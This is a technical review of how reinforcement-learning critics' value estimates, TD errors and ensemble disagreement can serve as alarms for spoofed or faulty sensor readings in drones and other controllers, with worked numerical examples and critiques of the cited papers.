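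The spoofing formula would work equally well with a target close to the goal, but Panda and Guo report results for only one target. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* also warns of the opposite error, in which attacks on the readings make the value estimates too high.

### How the detector works

Panda and Guo look for a change in the sequence of value estimates, because an alarm that went off whenever the estimate was low would also go off at every takeoff. They use Bayesian online change-point detection, which Adams and MacKay (2007) developed in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* for data that arrive one value at a time.

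The method estimates the run length $\ell$, which is the time since the data last changed. The run length returns to zero when a change occurs and otherwise grows by one per step. It can't be observed directly, so the algorithm keeps a probability for every possible value. Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. The average measurement differed between layers of rock, and the estimated run length dropped where the average changed abruptly.

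The user has to choose a hazard rate $H$, the probability that a change occurs at a given step if the current run has lasted until then. Gundersen (2019), in a tutorial also titled *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, explains that a constant hazard makes the process memoryless, so a change is equally likely after a short run and after a long one. A constant hazard equals $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of steps between changes. Adams and MacKay set $\lambda$ to 250 for the well, which gives $H = 0.004$. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller $\lambda$ makes the detector more sensitive.

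Before the flight, Panda and Guo calculate the mean and spread of the value estimates from clean flights. The detector then repeats these steps:

1. The critic outputs a value estimate $q_t$ for the current reading and action.
2. For each possible run length $\ell$, the detector calculates the predictive probability $p(q_t \mid \ell)$. This is the density of $q_t$ under a normal distribution centred on the mean $\mu_\ell$ of the values in that run.
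3. If the run continues, its length becomes $\ell + 1$, with weight $P(\ell)\,p(q_t \mid \ell)\,(1-H)$.
4. If the run ends, the length becomes 0. The weight of this outcome is $P(\ell)\,p(q_t \mid \ell)\,H$, summed over all $\ell$.
5. The detector divides every weight by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
6. It adds $q_t$ to the mean of each run: $\mu_\ell$ becomes $(\ell\mu_\ell + q_t)/(\ell + 1)$, with the run's new length as $\ell$.
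7. It raises the alarm if the most probable run length is no greater than a threshold $\tau$.

It might seem that a surprising value would make run length 0 more probable. With a constant hazard, this never happens. Let $S = \sum_\ell P(\ell)\,p(q_t \mid \ell)$. Then

$$P(\ell_t = 0 \mid q_{1:t}) = \frac{HS}{HS + (1-H)S} = H.$$

The new value affects only $S$, which cancels out, so if $H = 0.01$, run length 0 has a probability of 1% after every value, however strange. The alarm has to come from the next steps, when probability moves from the old, long run to a new, short one.

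### A sudden drop

Suppose $H = 0.01$ and the value estimate has been steady for a long time, then drops by four standard deviations and stays there. At the first low value, every existing run predicts the old mean, so all of them fit the new value equally badly. The new run gets a probability of 0.01 and the old run keeps the other 0.99.

The second low value makes the new run about 30 times as probable as the old one, one step after the drop. The new run's mean is now the first low value, so it predicts the second one well. The old run still predicts a value four standard deviations higher, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-4^2/2} = e^{-8}$, or about 0.00034, relative to the new run. The weights are now 0.01 for the new run and 0.99 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.00033 for the old one. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the new run's mean, which is based on a single value.

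With smaller drops, the evidence takes longer to accumulate. For a drop of $k$ standard deviations, the old run's relative weight after $n$ further steps is $0.99\,e^{-nk^2/2}$. With the same simplifications, the delays are:

| Lasting drop, in standard deviations | Steps after the first low value until the new run is more probable |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 37 |

The threshold $\tau$ can turn some of these delayed detections into misses. After a drop of one standard deviation, the new run is already 10 steps long when it becomes the most probable. An alarm with $\tau = 5$ would miss the drop, because the most probable run length never falls to 5 or below. Panda and Guo give no values for $H$ or $\tau$, so a reader can't work out the smallest drop their alarm would detect.

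The alarm rule also needs two additions in practice. The run length is short at the start of every flight because there are few data, so the rule as written would raise an alarm during the first $\tau$ steps. After a real change, the alarm would switch off as soon as the new run was longer than $\tau$, even though the attack was still going on. An operator would have to ignore alarms during the first $\tau$ steps and keep any later alarm on.

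### Why a slow drift is harder

Adams and MacKay designed the method for abrupt changes. They assume that all values within a run are independent draws from the same distribution. During a slow drift, each value is close to the ones before it, so no single step gives strong evidence of a change. A new run would also fit poorly, because its mean would lag behind the latest value.

Suppose the value estimate falls by a tenth of a standard deviation per step. By a similar calculation with $H = 0.01$, a new run becomes more probable than the old one after 15 steps, when the estimate is 1.5 standard deviations below normal. The new run is already about 10 steps long by then, so an alarm with $\tau = 5$ would again miss the change.

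The detector treats a steady rise in the value estimates as a change, just as it does a steady fall. This is a problem because the estimates rise during normal flights. If they rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per step, the detector would detect a change after 15 steps without any attack.

A large enough standard deviation prevents such false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive. Panda and Guo estimate the spread from clean flights. If they pooled the values from all stages of those flights, the spread includes the normal rise. For values that climb evenly from the bottom of a range to the top, the standard deviation is the range divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or 29% of it. Even a fall from the highest normal value to the lowest would then be only 3.5 standard deviations. (The paper's formula for the standard deviation actually gives the variance, so it is unclear which of the two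 the detector used.)

A better baseline for a drone would be the value estimates from clean flights at the same stage of the trip. The detector raised few false alarms in Panda and Guo's task, which suggests that it didn't need this refinement there. The assumption of a steady mean could matter more on a task whose normal values rise more steeply or less regularly.

### How it compared with other detectors

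Panda and Guo compared their detector with three others over 20 test flights:

| Detector | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian change-point detection | Looks for a change in the critic's value estimates | Accuracy close to perfect, with few misses and few false alarms |
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network with memory learns to reproduce normal sequences, and a large error triggers the alarm | More false alarms |
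| Page-Hinkley test | Adds up deviations from the running mean until the total passes a threshold | Lower accuracy and frequent misses |
| Signal thresholds | Checks the satellite signals against fixed limits | Lower accuracy and frequent misses |

The paper reports the figures in this table only in a bar chart. Panda and Guo give no detection delay, although they argue that fast detection is the main advantage of their method. They also don't say whether they measured accuracy over time steps or whole flights. This matters because an alarm that can switch off during an attack could detect every attack and still be wrong on most time steps.

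Twenty flights is a small sample. Even a detector that caught 20 out of 20 attacks could have a true miss rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). All the attacks also followed the same pattern, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would miss attacks with a different pattern.

The signal thresholds had almost no chance of detecting the attack, because the simulated attacker matched the properties of the real signals. Their failure confirms that the attack worked as designed, but it is little evidence of how good the critic-based alarm is.

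The poor result of the Page-Hinkley test is more surprising. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes it as particularly effective for lasting shifts in the mean and for gradual trends. This attack should produce both. The test is closely related to the cumulative sum, which Mittag and colleagues write as

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

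To detect a fall, let $e_t$ be the negative of the value estimate and $\nu$ the normal average of $e_t$. The slack $k$ stops small random deviations from adding up. With a slack of 0.5 standard deviations and an alarm threshold of 5, a lasting drop of four standard deviations adds 3.5 to the cumulative sum per step and sets off the alarm at the second low value. If the estimate instead falls by a tenth of a standard deviation per step, the sum passes the threshold at step 15. In both cases, the Bayesian method's new run took over at the same step in the earlier calculations.

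These calculations leave out noise, but they suggest that the Bayesian method has no large built-in advantage in speed. The gap in the experiment could come from Panda and Guo's settings for the Page-Hinkley test or from the signal they applied it to, neither of which they report.

The experiment also didn't compare the detector with a simpler alarm on the reported distance to the goal. This attack makes that distance grow, which a working controller would rarely allow for long. The alarm would need no critic, and since the distance dominates the reward away from the obstacle, it might work about as well. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the detector's success depends on the critic.

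### Replications and follow-ups

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* came out as a preprint in July 2025, and the group's related paper on the drone task still cites it as a preprint.

The group has also worked on keeping the drone flying safely during an attack. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), Panda and Guo study switching between several robust controllers when an attacker manipulates the sensors. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Guo and Perrusquía adapt the controller and its critic to increasingly strong false readings.

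The adaptation paper contains an attack that would be a harder test for the alarm. When the drone nears an obstacle, the attacker shifts the drone's reported position away from it, by at most 8 m and at a limited speed, so the obstacle appears farther away than it is. Most controllers still reached the goal, although some took much longer. Their value estimates could therefore have risen towards zero as in a normal flight, even while the drones passed closer to obstacles than their readings indicated. The paper doesn't apply the change-point alarm to this attack.

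Other researchers have looked for changes in value functions to decide which part of a stored dataset to use for further training. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that tests whether the optimal $Q$ function changed over the course of the dataset. Such a test can show that old data no longer match the current environment, but it wasn't designed to raise an alarm during flight.

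*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. It could have provided an independent test, because the lander's controller is a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of every available action at each step to choose the best one. But none of the detectors monitors these estimates.

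## Why the value estimate falls, rises or looks normal

The drone's value estimate fell because the spoofed position was far from the goal. A spoofed position close to the goal would probably have raised the estimate, and some positions would have left it unchanged. The estimate doesn't directly measure the harm to the drone, because the critic receives only the false reading and the action the controller derived from it.

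### Three quantities that corruption separates

With honest readings, an accurate critic's output equals the value of the true state, which is also the average return that the controller goes on to obtain. Corruption splits this number into three. In the notation of the state-adversarial process, where $\nu(s)$ is the reading that the controller receives in state $s$, they are:

- $V_\pi(s)$, the value that the true state would have with honest readings
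- $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$, the expected return under the corruption
- $V_\pi(\nu(s))$, the critic's output for the false reading, which is the value estimate

An onboard monitor has access only to the value estimate. A DDPG critic also receives the action, but the action comes from the same false reading, so it adds no information about the true state.

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed controller and a fixed corruption behave together like one controller, which takes the true state as input and produces odd actions. The return under corruption is the ordinary value of this combined controller. The critic's training covered a different controller, the one with honest readings, so its output is wrong in two ways:

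$$\underbrace{V_\pi(\nu(s)) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)}_{\text{estimate minus return}} = \underbrace{\big[V_\pi(\nu(s)) - V_\pi(s)\big]}_{\text{wrong state}} + \underbrace{\big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\big]}_{\text{wrong controller}}.$$

The wrong-state term is positive when the false reading looks better than the true state and negative when it looks worse. The wrong-controller term is the expected return lost to the corruption. It can't be negative if the original controller is optimal, because no controller, with or without corrupted observations, can get a higher expected return.

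### A worked example

We can calculate all three quantities for a plant whose state is a single number $x$. An action $u$ moves the plant to $x' = x + u$, and the reward is $-x^2$, which is highest at $x = 0$. The controller outputs $u = -0.5 \times$ the reading, and the discount factor is 0.8.

With honest readings, the position halves at every step, so the next reward is a quarter of the current one. After discounting, each term of the return is 0.2 times the term before it, which gives

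$$V(x) = -\frac{x^2}{1 - 0.2} = -1.25\,x^2.$$

Suppose the critic has learned this formula exactly. Then any difference between its output and the return comes from the false readings rather than from poor training.

In the first fault, the plant is at rest at 0 when the sensor starts to read 4 too high. The controller pushes the plant away from 0 until the reading is 0:

| Steps after onset | True position | Reading | Value estimate | Return from here on |
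|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −20 | −46.7 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −5 | −58.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −1.25 | −67.9 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −73.6 |
| At rest | −4 | 0 | 0 | −80 |

The value estimate drops to −20 and then recovers completely to 0, while the return gets worse at every step. Once the plant is at rest, it receives a reward of −16 per step forever, so with a discount factor of 0.8 the return is −16/(1 − 0.8) = −80, and the estimate is 80 too high. The value of the true position with accurate readings would be −20, so the wrong-state term contributes 20 of this error and the wrong-controller term contributes 60.

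In the second fault, the plant is approaching 0 from the right, and the sensor freezes at 4 just as the plant reaches 4. The first frozen reading is correct, and the value estimate of −20 would also be correct if the sensor were working. But the controller now outputs −2 at every step, which takes the plant to 2, 0, −2, −4 and so on without limit. The return from the moment of freezing is −480. The symptom is that the estimate stays at −20 instead of rising to −5 and then −1.25, as it would with a working sensor.

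In the third fault, the sensor sticks at 0 while the plant is at 3, as happens when software replaces a lost signal with zero. The controller does nothing, so the plant stays at 3 and the return is −9/(1 − 0.8) = −45, but the value estimate is 0, its highest possible value.

The next table adds two signals that an onboard computer could calculate. The TD error uses a reward computed from the reading. The prediction error is how far the new reading is from the expected one, which is the previous reading plus the action. "At onset" refers to the step from the last correct reading to the first false one.

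| Fault | Value estimate | Return | TD error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 4 too high, from $x = 0$ | Drops to −20, then climbs to 0 | −46.7 at onset, −80 at rest | −16 at onset, then 0 | 4 at onset, then 0 |
| Stuck at 4 | Stays at −20 | −480 at onset, then lower | −12 at every step | 2 at every step |
| Stuck at 0, with the plant at 3 | 0 | −45 | 0 after onset | 0 after onset |

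After the bias sets in, the readings 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 match what a working sensor would report for a plant that started at 4. Both errors are therefore zero, and a monitor that missed the bias at the first step cannot use them to detect it later. The reading stuck at 4 remains detectable because the controller keeps acting and the reading never changes. If the reading is stuck at 0, the controller's action is also 0, so the reading is not expected to change.

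The third fault does cause a detectable change when it starts. If the last correct reading was 6, the controller moved the plant to 3, but the new reading is 0. The prediction error is 3, the value estimate jumps from −45 to 0, and the TD error is +9. A positive TD error normally means that a step went better than expected, so an alarm triggered only by negative TD errors would miss the fault.

If the reward instead comes from a separate, working sensor, the TD error in this example is the square of the reading minus the square of the true position whenever the readings change as the critic expects. The plant with the biased sensor has a TD error of −16 at every step once it is at rest, and the plant whose sensor sticks at 0 has −9. Before the plant with the biased sensor comes to rest, however, its TD error is −16 at onset and then +16, 0, −8 and −12 on the following steps, so an average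 over the first few steps would hide much of the error.

### When the estimate can only fall, and when it doesn't move

Whether the value estimate first rises or falls depends on how good the true state is. At $x = 0$ the estimate is already at its maximum, so every false reading lowers it. Even zero-mean noise lowers it on average, and a standard deviation of 2 gives an average estimate of −1.25 × 4 = −5. When the plant is in a bad state, a false reading can also raise the estimate. At $x = 10$, where the true state gives an estimate of −125, any false reading between −10 and 10 does so.

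If researchers test a value-based alarm only by starting the corruption while the controller is doing well, most false readings will look worse than the truth, and the value estimate will seem to fall reliably. Starting the corruption while the plant is in difficulty could give the opposite impression.

Some false readings don't change the value estimate, because the formula gives them the same value as the true reading. Suppose the controller has just moved the plant from 6 to 3 when the sensor develops a bias of −6 and reports −3. The formula gives −11.25 for both 3 and −3, so the estimate is the same as it would be without the bias. The TD error is zero, even at onset. The controller then pushes the plant to the right, away from 0, and the plant settles at 6, with a return of −180. Only the prediction error, which is 6 at onset, reveals the fault.

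### The same calculation for the drone

The equations in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* suggest that the fall in the drone's value estimate resembled the case of the reading stuck at 4. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report TD errors or returns for the attacked flights.

During the drift, when the drone moves 1 m, its reported position changes by only $1 - \alpha_t$ metres, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight of the attacker's fixed point. After the drift, the drone's actions no longer affect its reported position, so the reported distance to the goal stays large.

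A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. In the layout used earlier, (0, 0, 0) is 15.2 units from the goal and the flight starts 12.8 units away. A drone at (0, 0, 0) would receive −15.2/12.8, or about −1.18, per step. If a normal flight from there took 200 steps at a steady speed and met no obstacle, its discounted return would be about −67, and an accurate critic would output that number. With the position frozen, the estimate stays at −67, and the TD error at every step is

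$$-1.18 + 0.99 \times (-67) + 67 \approx -0.5.$$

The critic predicts progress, but the readings show none. The 200 steps are an assumption, but the sign of the TD error doesn't depend on the exact number.

If the reported position freezes, the drone itself would probably keep flying in a straight line, obstacle avoidance aside, like the plant that moves 2 units per step. On a real aircraft, the formula for the pull towards the goal has to use the reported position, so a frozen position produces a constant pull in one direction.

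The result depends on which fixed point the attacker chooses. With a point next to the goal, as with the reading stuck at 0, the value estimate would be high but the drone wouldn't arrive. Away from the obstacle, a false position on the opposite side of the goal, at the same distance as the true position, would give about the same estimate but make the drone turn around.

### A low estimate doesn't imply a harmful action

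The errors so far have lasted for many steps, but a single false reading shows more clearly how little the value estimate is related to the harm. Suppose the plant is at 3 and the sensor gives one wrong reading before it recovers. The value of the resulting action $u$ is then $Q(x, u)$, where $x$ is the *true* position. In this example, it equals $-x^2 - (x+u)^2$.

| Reading with the plant at 3 | Value estimate | Action | Value of that action from the true position |
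|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | −11.25 | −1.5 | −11.25 |
| 9 | −101.25 | −4.5 | −11.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −18 |
| −3 | −11.25 | +1.5 | −29.25 |

The reading of 9 produces by far the lowest estimate and does no harm. It makes the plant overshoot to −1.5, which is as good as the 1.5 that the honest reading leads to. The most harmful reading in the table, −3, doesn't change the estimate. (A reading of 6 would even help, because this controller corrects only half of the reported distance and would then move the plant exactly to 0.)

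An attacker who chose the reading within 6 units of the truth that had the lowest value estimate would pick 9 and achieve nothing in that step. This is one way a critic can be a poor guide to damaging attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that the critic from the controller's training is often a sub-optimal or impractical basis for an attack, and they designed two strong attacks that don't need it.

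The drone task also has harmless low-value readings. In the group's description of the task, the pull towards the goal has a constant strength, so drones 5 and 10 units from the goal on the same line are pulled equally hard in the same direction. If no obstacle is near, a position error along that line lowers the value estimate without changing the movement, at least until the drone gets close to the goal.

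### Attacks that lower the estimate on purpose

Low estimates and bad actions can still occur together, particularly when the actor and the critic share part of a network. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four controllers of the Dreamer family. These learn a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how this state will change. Both the actor and the critic take this state as input.

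The test covered 20 simulated tasks, ten in which a robot arm handles objects and ten that involve skills such as balancing, walking and reaching. The simulated attacker had full access to the networks and made small changes to the images, with one of five aims. For each of the 80 pairs of controller and task, the researchers determined which aim reduced performance the most:

| Aim of the altered images | Pairs in which it did the most damage |
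|---|---|
| Lower the critic's output | 32 |
| Make the actor's choice of action more random | 28 |
| Change the actor's action distribution | 12 |
| Move the internal state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Make the internal state conflict with the world model's prediction | 4 |

Random changes to the images did much less damage than these targeted ones. So images the critic scored as bad tended to make the controller perform badly, even though the attack's objective did not include the action.

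*ARB4WM* attributes this to the critic's role in judging imagined sequences of events and guiding the actor's learning. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the attacks took place after training, when the parameters were frozen, and the actor computes its action from the internal state, not from the critic's output. The attacks more likely work through the internal state, since an image that changes it enough to lower the critic's output also changes the actor's input. In the one-dimensional plant, the actor and the critic share only the reading, and a low estimate is much less closely linked to a bad action.

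The counts show which aim did the most damage in each pair, but not by how much. They also give only limited support for a value-based alarm. Such an alarm most easily detects attacks that aim for low estimates, but in 48 of the 80 pairs, one of the four other aims did more damage, and none of those four requires the estimate to fall. An attacker who knew about the alarm could choose one of them.

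Memory can prolong the effects of corruption. When the attacker altered only half of the images in an episode, altering the first half generally did more damage than altering the second. *ARB4WM* attributes this to the internal state, which carries information from one step to the next and can remain wrong after the images are normal again. The critic reads the same state, so its output could also stay abnormal for some time after the corruption ends. A critic without memory, such as the one in the worked example, returns to the correct value with the first uncorrupted reading.

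### What the networks output far from their training data

An exact critic is a convenient assumption. A real one is a neural network that fits the returns of states it met in training, and nothing fixes its output elsewhere. Suppose that training covered positions from −5 to 5 evenly and that the network matches $-1.25x^2$ there. The sensor then fails and reads 40. The output depends on how the network continues beyond 5:

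| Behaviour beyond the training data | Output for a reading of 40 |
|---|---|
| Follows the exact formula | −2,000 |
| Continues in a straight line from the edge | −469 |
| Stays at the value it had at the edge | −31 |
| Returns to the average of its training values | −10 |

The exact formula is the least likely of these. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so along any straight line of inputs it eventually becomes a straight line. No training data determine the slope of that last piece. It could even slope upwards, which would give an absurd reading a very high value estimate.

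The estimate could realistically return to the average. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of many networks moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best guess a network could make without any input, which for a squared-error loss is the average of the training targets. They studied networks trained on labelled data, not critics. If a critic behaved the same way, it would give a reading of 40 a value of about −10, the same as an ordinary position of 2.9. The estimate would fall if the plant had been near 0 and rise if it had been near 5. It would hardly change if the plant had been near 2.9, even though 40 is the most implausible reading in the example.

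Reinforcement learning from stored data, known as offline reinforcement learning, has a related problem called extrapolation error. The critic's training target includes its own output for the next reading and the action that the current actor would take there. If the data do not include that action, the output can be far too high, and training then pushes the actor towards that action because of the overestimate. The error also feeds into the targets of earlier steps. An excess of 1 in every target adds up to an excess of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the final values, which is 5 with a discount factor of 0.8 and 100 with 0.99. A controller that can try the action on the plant gets a poor result, which corrects the mistake, but training only on stored data does not allow this correction.

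Offline learning tends to produce value estimates that are too high because the actor selects actions for their high scores. A broken sensor doesn't select readings that way, so the errors it exposes in a frozen critic can have either sign, and there is no reason to expect mostly high estimates. An attacker, however, could look for readings that the critic overestimates.

Many actors end in a function that keeps the action within fixed limits, so readings far outside the training data often lead to the largest permitted action. Readings of 40 and 400 then lead to the same action, even if the critic's value estimates for them differ.

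Network error matters less when the false reading is a value that was common in training. The sensor stuck at 0 gives both networks such an input, and their outputs are accurate for a plant that is actually at 0.

### Do false readings make the estimate too low or too high?

The research group behind the drone experiment has described both underestimation and over-estimation of value. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, write that adversarial transitions often lead to "systematic underestimation of value distributions". *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, which uses much of the same method, warns of over-estimation instead. In the drone experiment, the estimates fell.

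Part of the conflict arises because a value estimate can fall relative to earlier estimates and still be higher than the return, which makes it an over-estimate. When the sensor in the worked example starts to read 4 too high, the estimate falls from 0 to −20, but the return is −46.7, so the estimate is still too high. When the reading is stuck at 4, the estimate is also −20, but the return is −480.

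We can also expect over-estimation from a good controller because its wrong-controller term can't be negative. The estimate is therefore at least as high as the return whenever the false reading has at least as high a value as the true state. Under-estimation occurs only when the false reading's value is lower than the true state's by more than the corruption reduces the return. For example, if the plant is at 3 and the sensor reads 2 too high from then on, the estimate is −31.25 and the return is −17.9. This under-estimation is temporary, because the plant settles at −2, where the estimate is 0 and the return is −20.

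The measurements by Panda and colleagues can't be used to decide between the two claims, because they don't show the direction in which TD errors shift under attack. They are Wasserstein distances between the distribution of TD errors in normal operation and the distribution under attack. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. It has no sign, so if all normal TD errors are 0, a shift to −12 and a shift to +12 both give a distance of 12.

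The distance grew with the strength of the attack in the simulations. The attacker could change each entry of the reading by one to five times its normal standard deviation, which at the upper end puts the readings far outside the training distribution. Under strong attacks, the TD errors of the ordinary DDPG controller formed several separate clusters. This suggests that the shift varied between situations, so the value estimate may not be consistently too high or too low, even for one controller and one type of attack.

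Panda and colleagues also present a proof that the distance always grows with attack strength for a controller that doesn't adapt. They show that an upper limit on the change in TD error grows, then conclude that the change itself must grow, which doesn't follow. The biased sensor is a counterexample when the reward is computed from the reading, because its TD error after onset is then 0 for any constant bias. When the reward is computed from the true position and the plant is at rest, the TD error is minus the square of the bias, so the claim holds.

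Their spoofing test is closer to the disputed question, but it reports rewards rather than value estimates. A constant position offset of 0.05 units reduced the rewards of every controller tested. The average total reward was −71 for ordinary DDPG and between −248 and −363 for four controllers from earlier robust or adversarial training methods. An offset that small changes the distance to the goal by at most 0.05 units on a trip of almost 13, so a smooth critic's estimate should hardly change. If the return falls substantially while the estimate stays the same, the estimate is too high. However, it is surprising that such a small offset would reduce rewards so much. The paper describes the offset as a bias applied at every time step but doesn't make clear whether the offsets accumulated.

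In the original drone experiment, whether the frozen value estimate was too high or too low depends on where the drone went. If the estimate was roughly −67, it would about match the return of a drone that stayed indefinitely at two thirds of its starting distance from the goal. It would be too high for a drone that stayed farther away and too low for one that stayed closer. The simulator has the drone's true position at every step, so the researchers could determine the error by plotting the return of each attacked flight beside the critic's output.

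## Alarms built on the critic

An onboard computer can look for false readings by calculating the critic's TD error at each step, or by running several critics side by side and measuring how much they disagree. The level of a value estimate is an unreliable sign of false readings.

### TD errors and the missing reward

Many controllers never calculate a reward after training, so they lack one of the inputs to the TD error. A reward designed for a simulator may depend on quantities that no onboard sensor measures. Even when a reward is available, it may be based on the same false reading. This would happen with the drone if its onboard computer used the spoofed position to calculate the reward.

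A TD error computed with a false reward can still reveal a frozen reading, as in the worked example. But it misses corruption that keeps successive readings consistent with each other, such as a constant bias after its onset.

*DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023) presents a TD-error alarm for a mobile radio network. Each radio, or node, uses a PPO controller to decide whether to send a data packet to one neighbour or broadcast it to all of them. The paper changes the original reward so that each node can calculate it alone. A node receives a reward when exactly one neighbour acknowledges the packet, and another reward when the packet reaches its final destination. It receives a penalty if no neighbour, or more than one, acknowledges the packet.

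The alarm works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the nodes run without anomalies and store their TD errors.
2. For each stored error, the detector calculates the distance to its nearest neighbours among the other stored errors. These distances show how isolated a normal error can be.
3. In use, the detector calculates the same distance for each new TD error. The p-value $p_t$ is the share of normal distances that are at least as large.
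4. It adds $\ell_t = \log(\alpha/p_t)$ to a running sum, where $\alpha$ is a chosen significance level. If the sum falls below zero, it returns to zero.
5. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold $h$.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a distance at the edge of the top 1% adds 1.6 to the sum, while a median distance subtracts 2.3. A normal step subtracts 2.0 on average, so isolated outliers have little effect. With $h = 10$, seven consecutive distances at the 1% level would set off the alarm. Normal TD errors don't have to average zero, so an imperfect critic can still work. The method detects both unusually high and unusually low TD errors.

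Yahja and colleagues trained the controller on 12-node networks without jamming, then tested the alarm on 50-node networks and on networks with a jammer. Both changes caused a lasting shift in the TD errors, which the running sum detected. The paper plots the trade-off between detections and false alarms but gives no numerical AUROC or detection delay.

The jamming test is more relevant to false readings than the test with the larger network, where the readings were accurate but the situation was unfamiliar. The jammer was closer to the sending node than to the receiving node, so a packet could arrive while its acknowledgement was lost. The sender would then record a failure that hadn't happened, and its reward would be false too. The alarm still worked because the critic had learned to expect acknowledgements.

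### An alarm that leaves out the reward

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Techniques to Detect Perturbation Attacks with an Actor-Critic Framework*, an Intel patent, avoid the problem of the missing reward by measuring only the change in the critic's output:

$$d_t = |Q_t - Q_{t-1}|.$$

They call this a "temporal difference", although it contains neither a reward nor a discount factor. The alarm goes off when $d_t$ exceeds a threshold.

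To set the threshold, they run the controller normally and under attack. If the largest normal score is no higher than the average score under attack, they use that largest normal score as the threshold. Otherwise, they set the threshold one to two standard deviations above the normal average. If normal scores followed a bell curve, 16% to 2% of normal steps would exceed this second threshold. At five steps per second, as in their driving simulator, that would mean a false alarm every 1.3 to 9 seconds.

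The test attack was the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's gradients to find small input changes that increase its error. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 92%, compared with 39% for a "random" case. They don't say whether this means random guessing, which should score about 50%, or random noise, which the patent describes as another attack. They also don't report how many drives they tested.

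The alarm looks for large changes in the critic's estimate, but these can also occur in normal operation. If the critic is accurate, its estimate changes on average by $(1-\gamma)Q_{t+1} - r_t$ per step. In the worked example, moving from 4 to 2 raises the estimate by 15. If the reading freezes at 4, the estimate doesn't change, so the score is zero and the alarm would miss the entire freeze. It could also miss a slow drift that stays below the threshold at every step.

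Wang and colleagues argue that the critic can detect subtle attacks because it evaluates the action as well as the reading. Whether it can depends on how the attack works. Suppose the plant in the worked example is at 3 and the correct action is −1.5. A tiny change to the input might leave the reading close to 3 but make the actor output +1.5. The critic would then evaluate a bad action at nearly the correct position, and its output would fall from −11.25 to about −29.

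If the sensor itself reports −3, the actor makes the same mistake, but the critic doesn't detect it because the action suits the reported position. A critic that takes the action as input can therefore detect some attacks that exploit errors in the actor's network, unless the same change also misleads the critic. PPO's critic can't do this because it doesn't receive the action.

### Value functions that look back

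A value function can also estimate past rewards. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a small drone that moves between four locations, one of which has a charger. The drone keeps a running total of the energy it has used since its last charge:

$$\bar G_t = R_t + \gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar G_{t-1}.$$

Here $R_t$ is the energy used in the last step. The factor $\gamma$ is 0 at the charger, which resets the total, and 1 elsewhere. The function learns the distribution of totals at each location from training data. The alarm estimates the probability of an anomaly as the share of that distribution that lies more than a set distance from the actual total. The drone doesn't need to store a log of its flight.

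The researchers ran the drone normally for 10,000 steps and then with a fault for another 10,000. One fault made it move clockwise with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. Another made it use an extra 2% of its battery on about half of the steps. The estimated probability of an anomaly became high in both cases. They also tested a simulated robot arm, whose rewards varied more, and acknowledged that false alarms were more likely there. They write that simple heuristics outperform their method on these tasks.

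None of these faults was a false reading. A false location reading would make the drone compare its energy use with the normal totals for the wrong place. That could reveal the error if the two places had clearly different totals and the energy measurement was still accurate.

### Why separately trained critics disagree

Disagreement between critics can be measured without the reward. Several critics start with different random parameters and learn the same task, sometimes from different samples of the data. They learn nearly the same value for each reading that is common in training. Their outputs for unfamiliar readings can differ because training doesn't determine them.

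Suppose five critics learn the formula $-1.25x^2$ from positions between −5 and 5. Their outputs might be:

| Reading | Outputs of the five critics | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.8, −4.9, −5.0, −5.1, −5.2 | 0.14 |
| 40, if each critic continues in a straight line | −311, −381, −451, −521, −591 | 99 |
| 40, if each critic returns to its training average | −10.2, −10.3, −10.4, −10.5, −10.6 | 0.14 |

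To set a threshold, the operator records the disagreement during normal operation. If it averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold one standard deviation above the average is 0.3. The monitor has to store the threshold and the parameters of all five critics, and run all five at every step.

The alarm would easily detect the reading of 40 in the second row but miss it in the third. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that the outputs of many networks do move towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, so critics could agree even when a reading is absurd.

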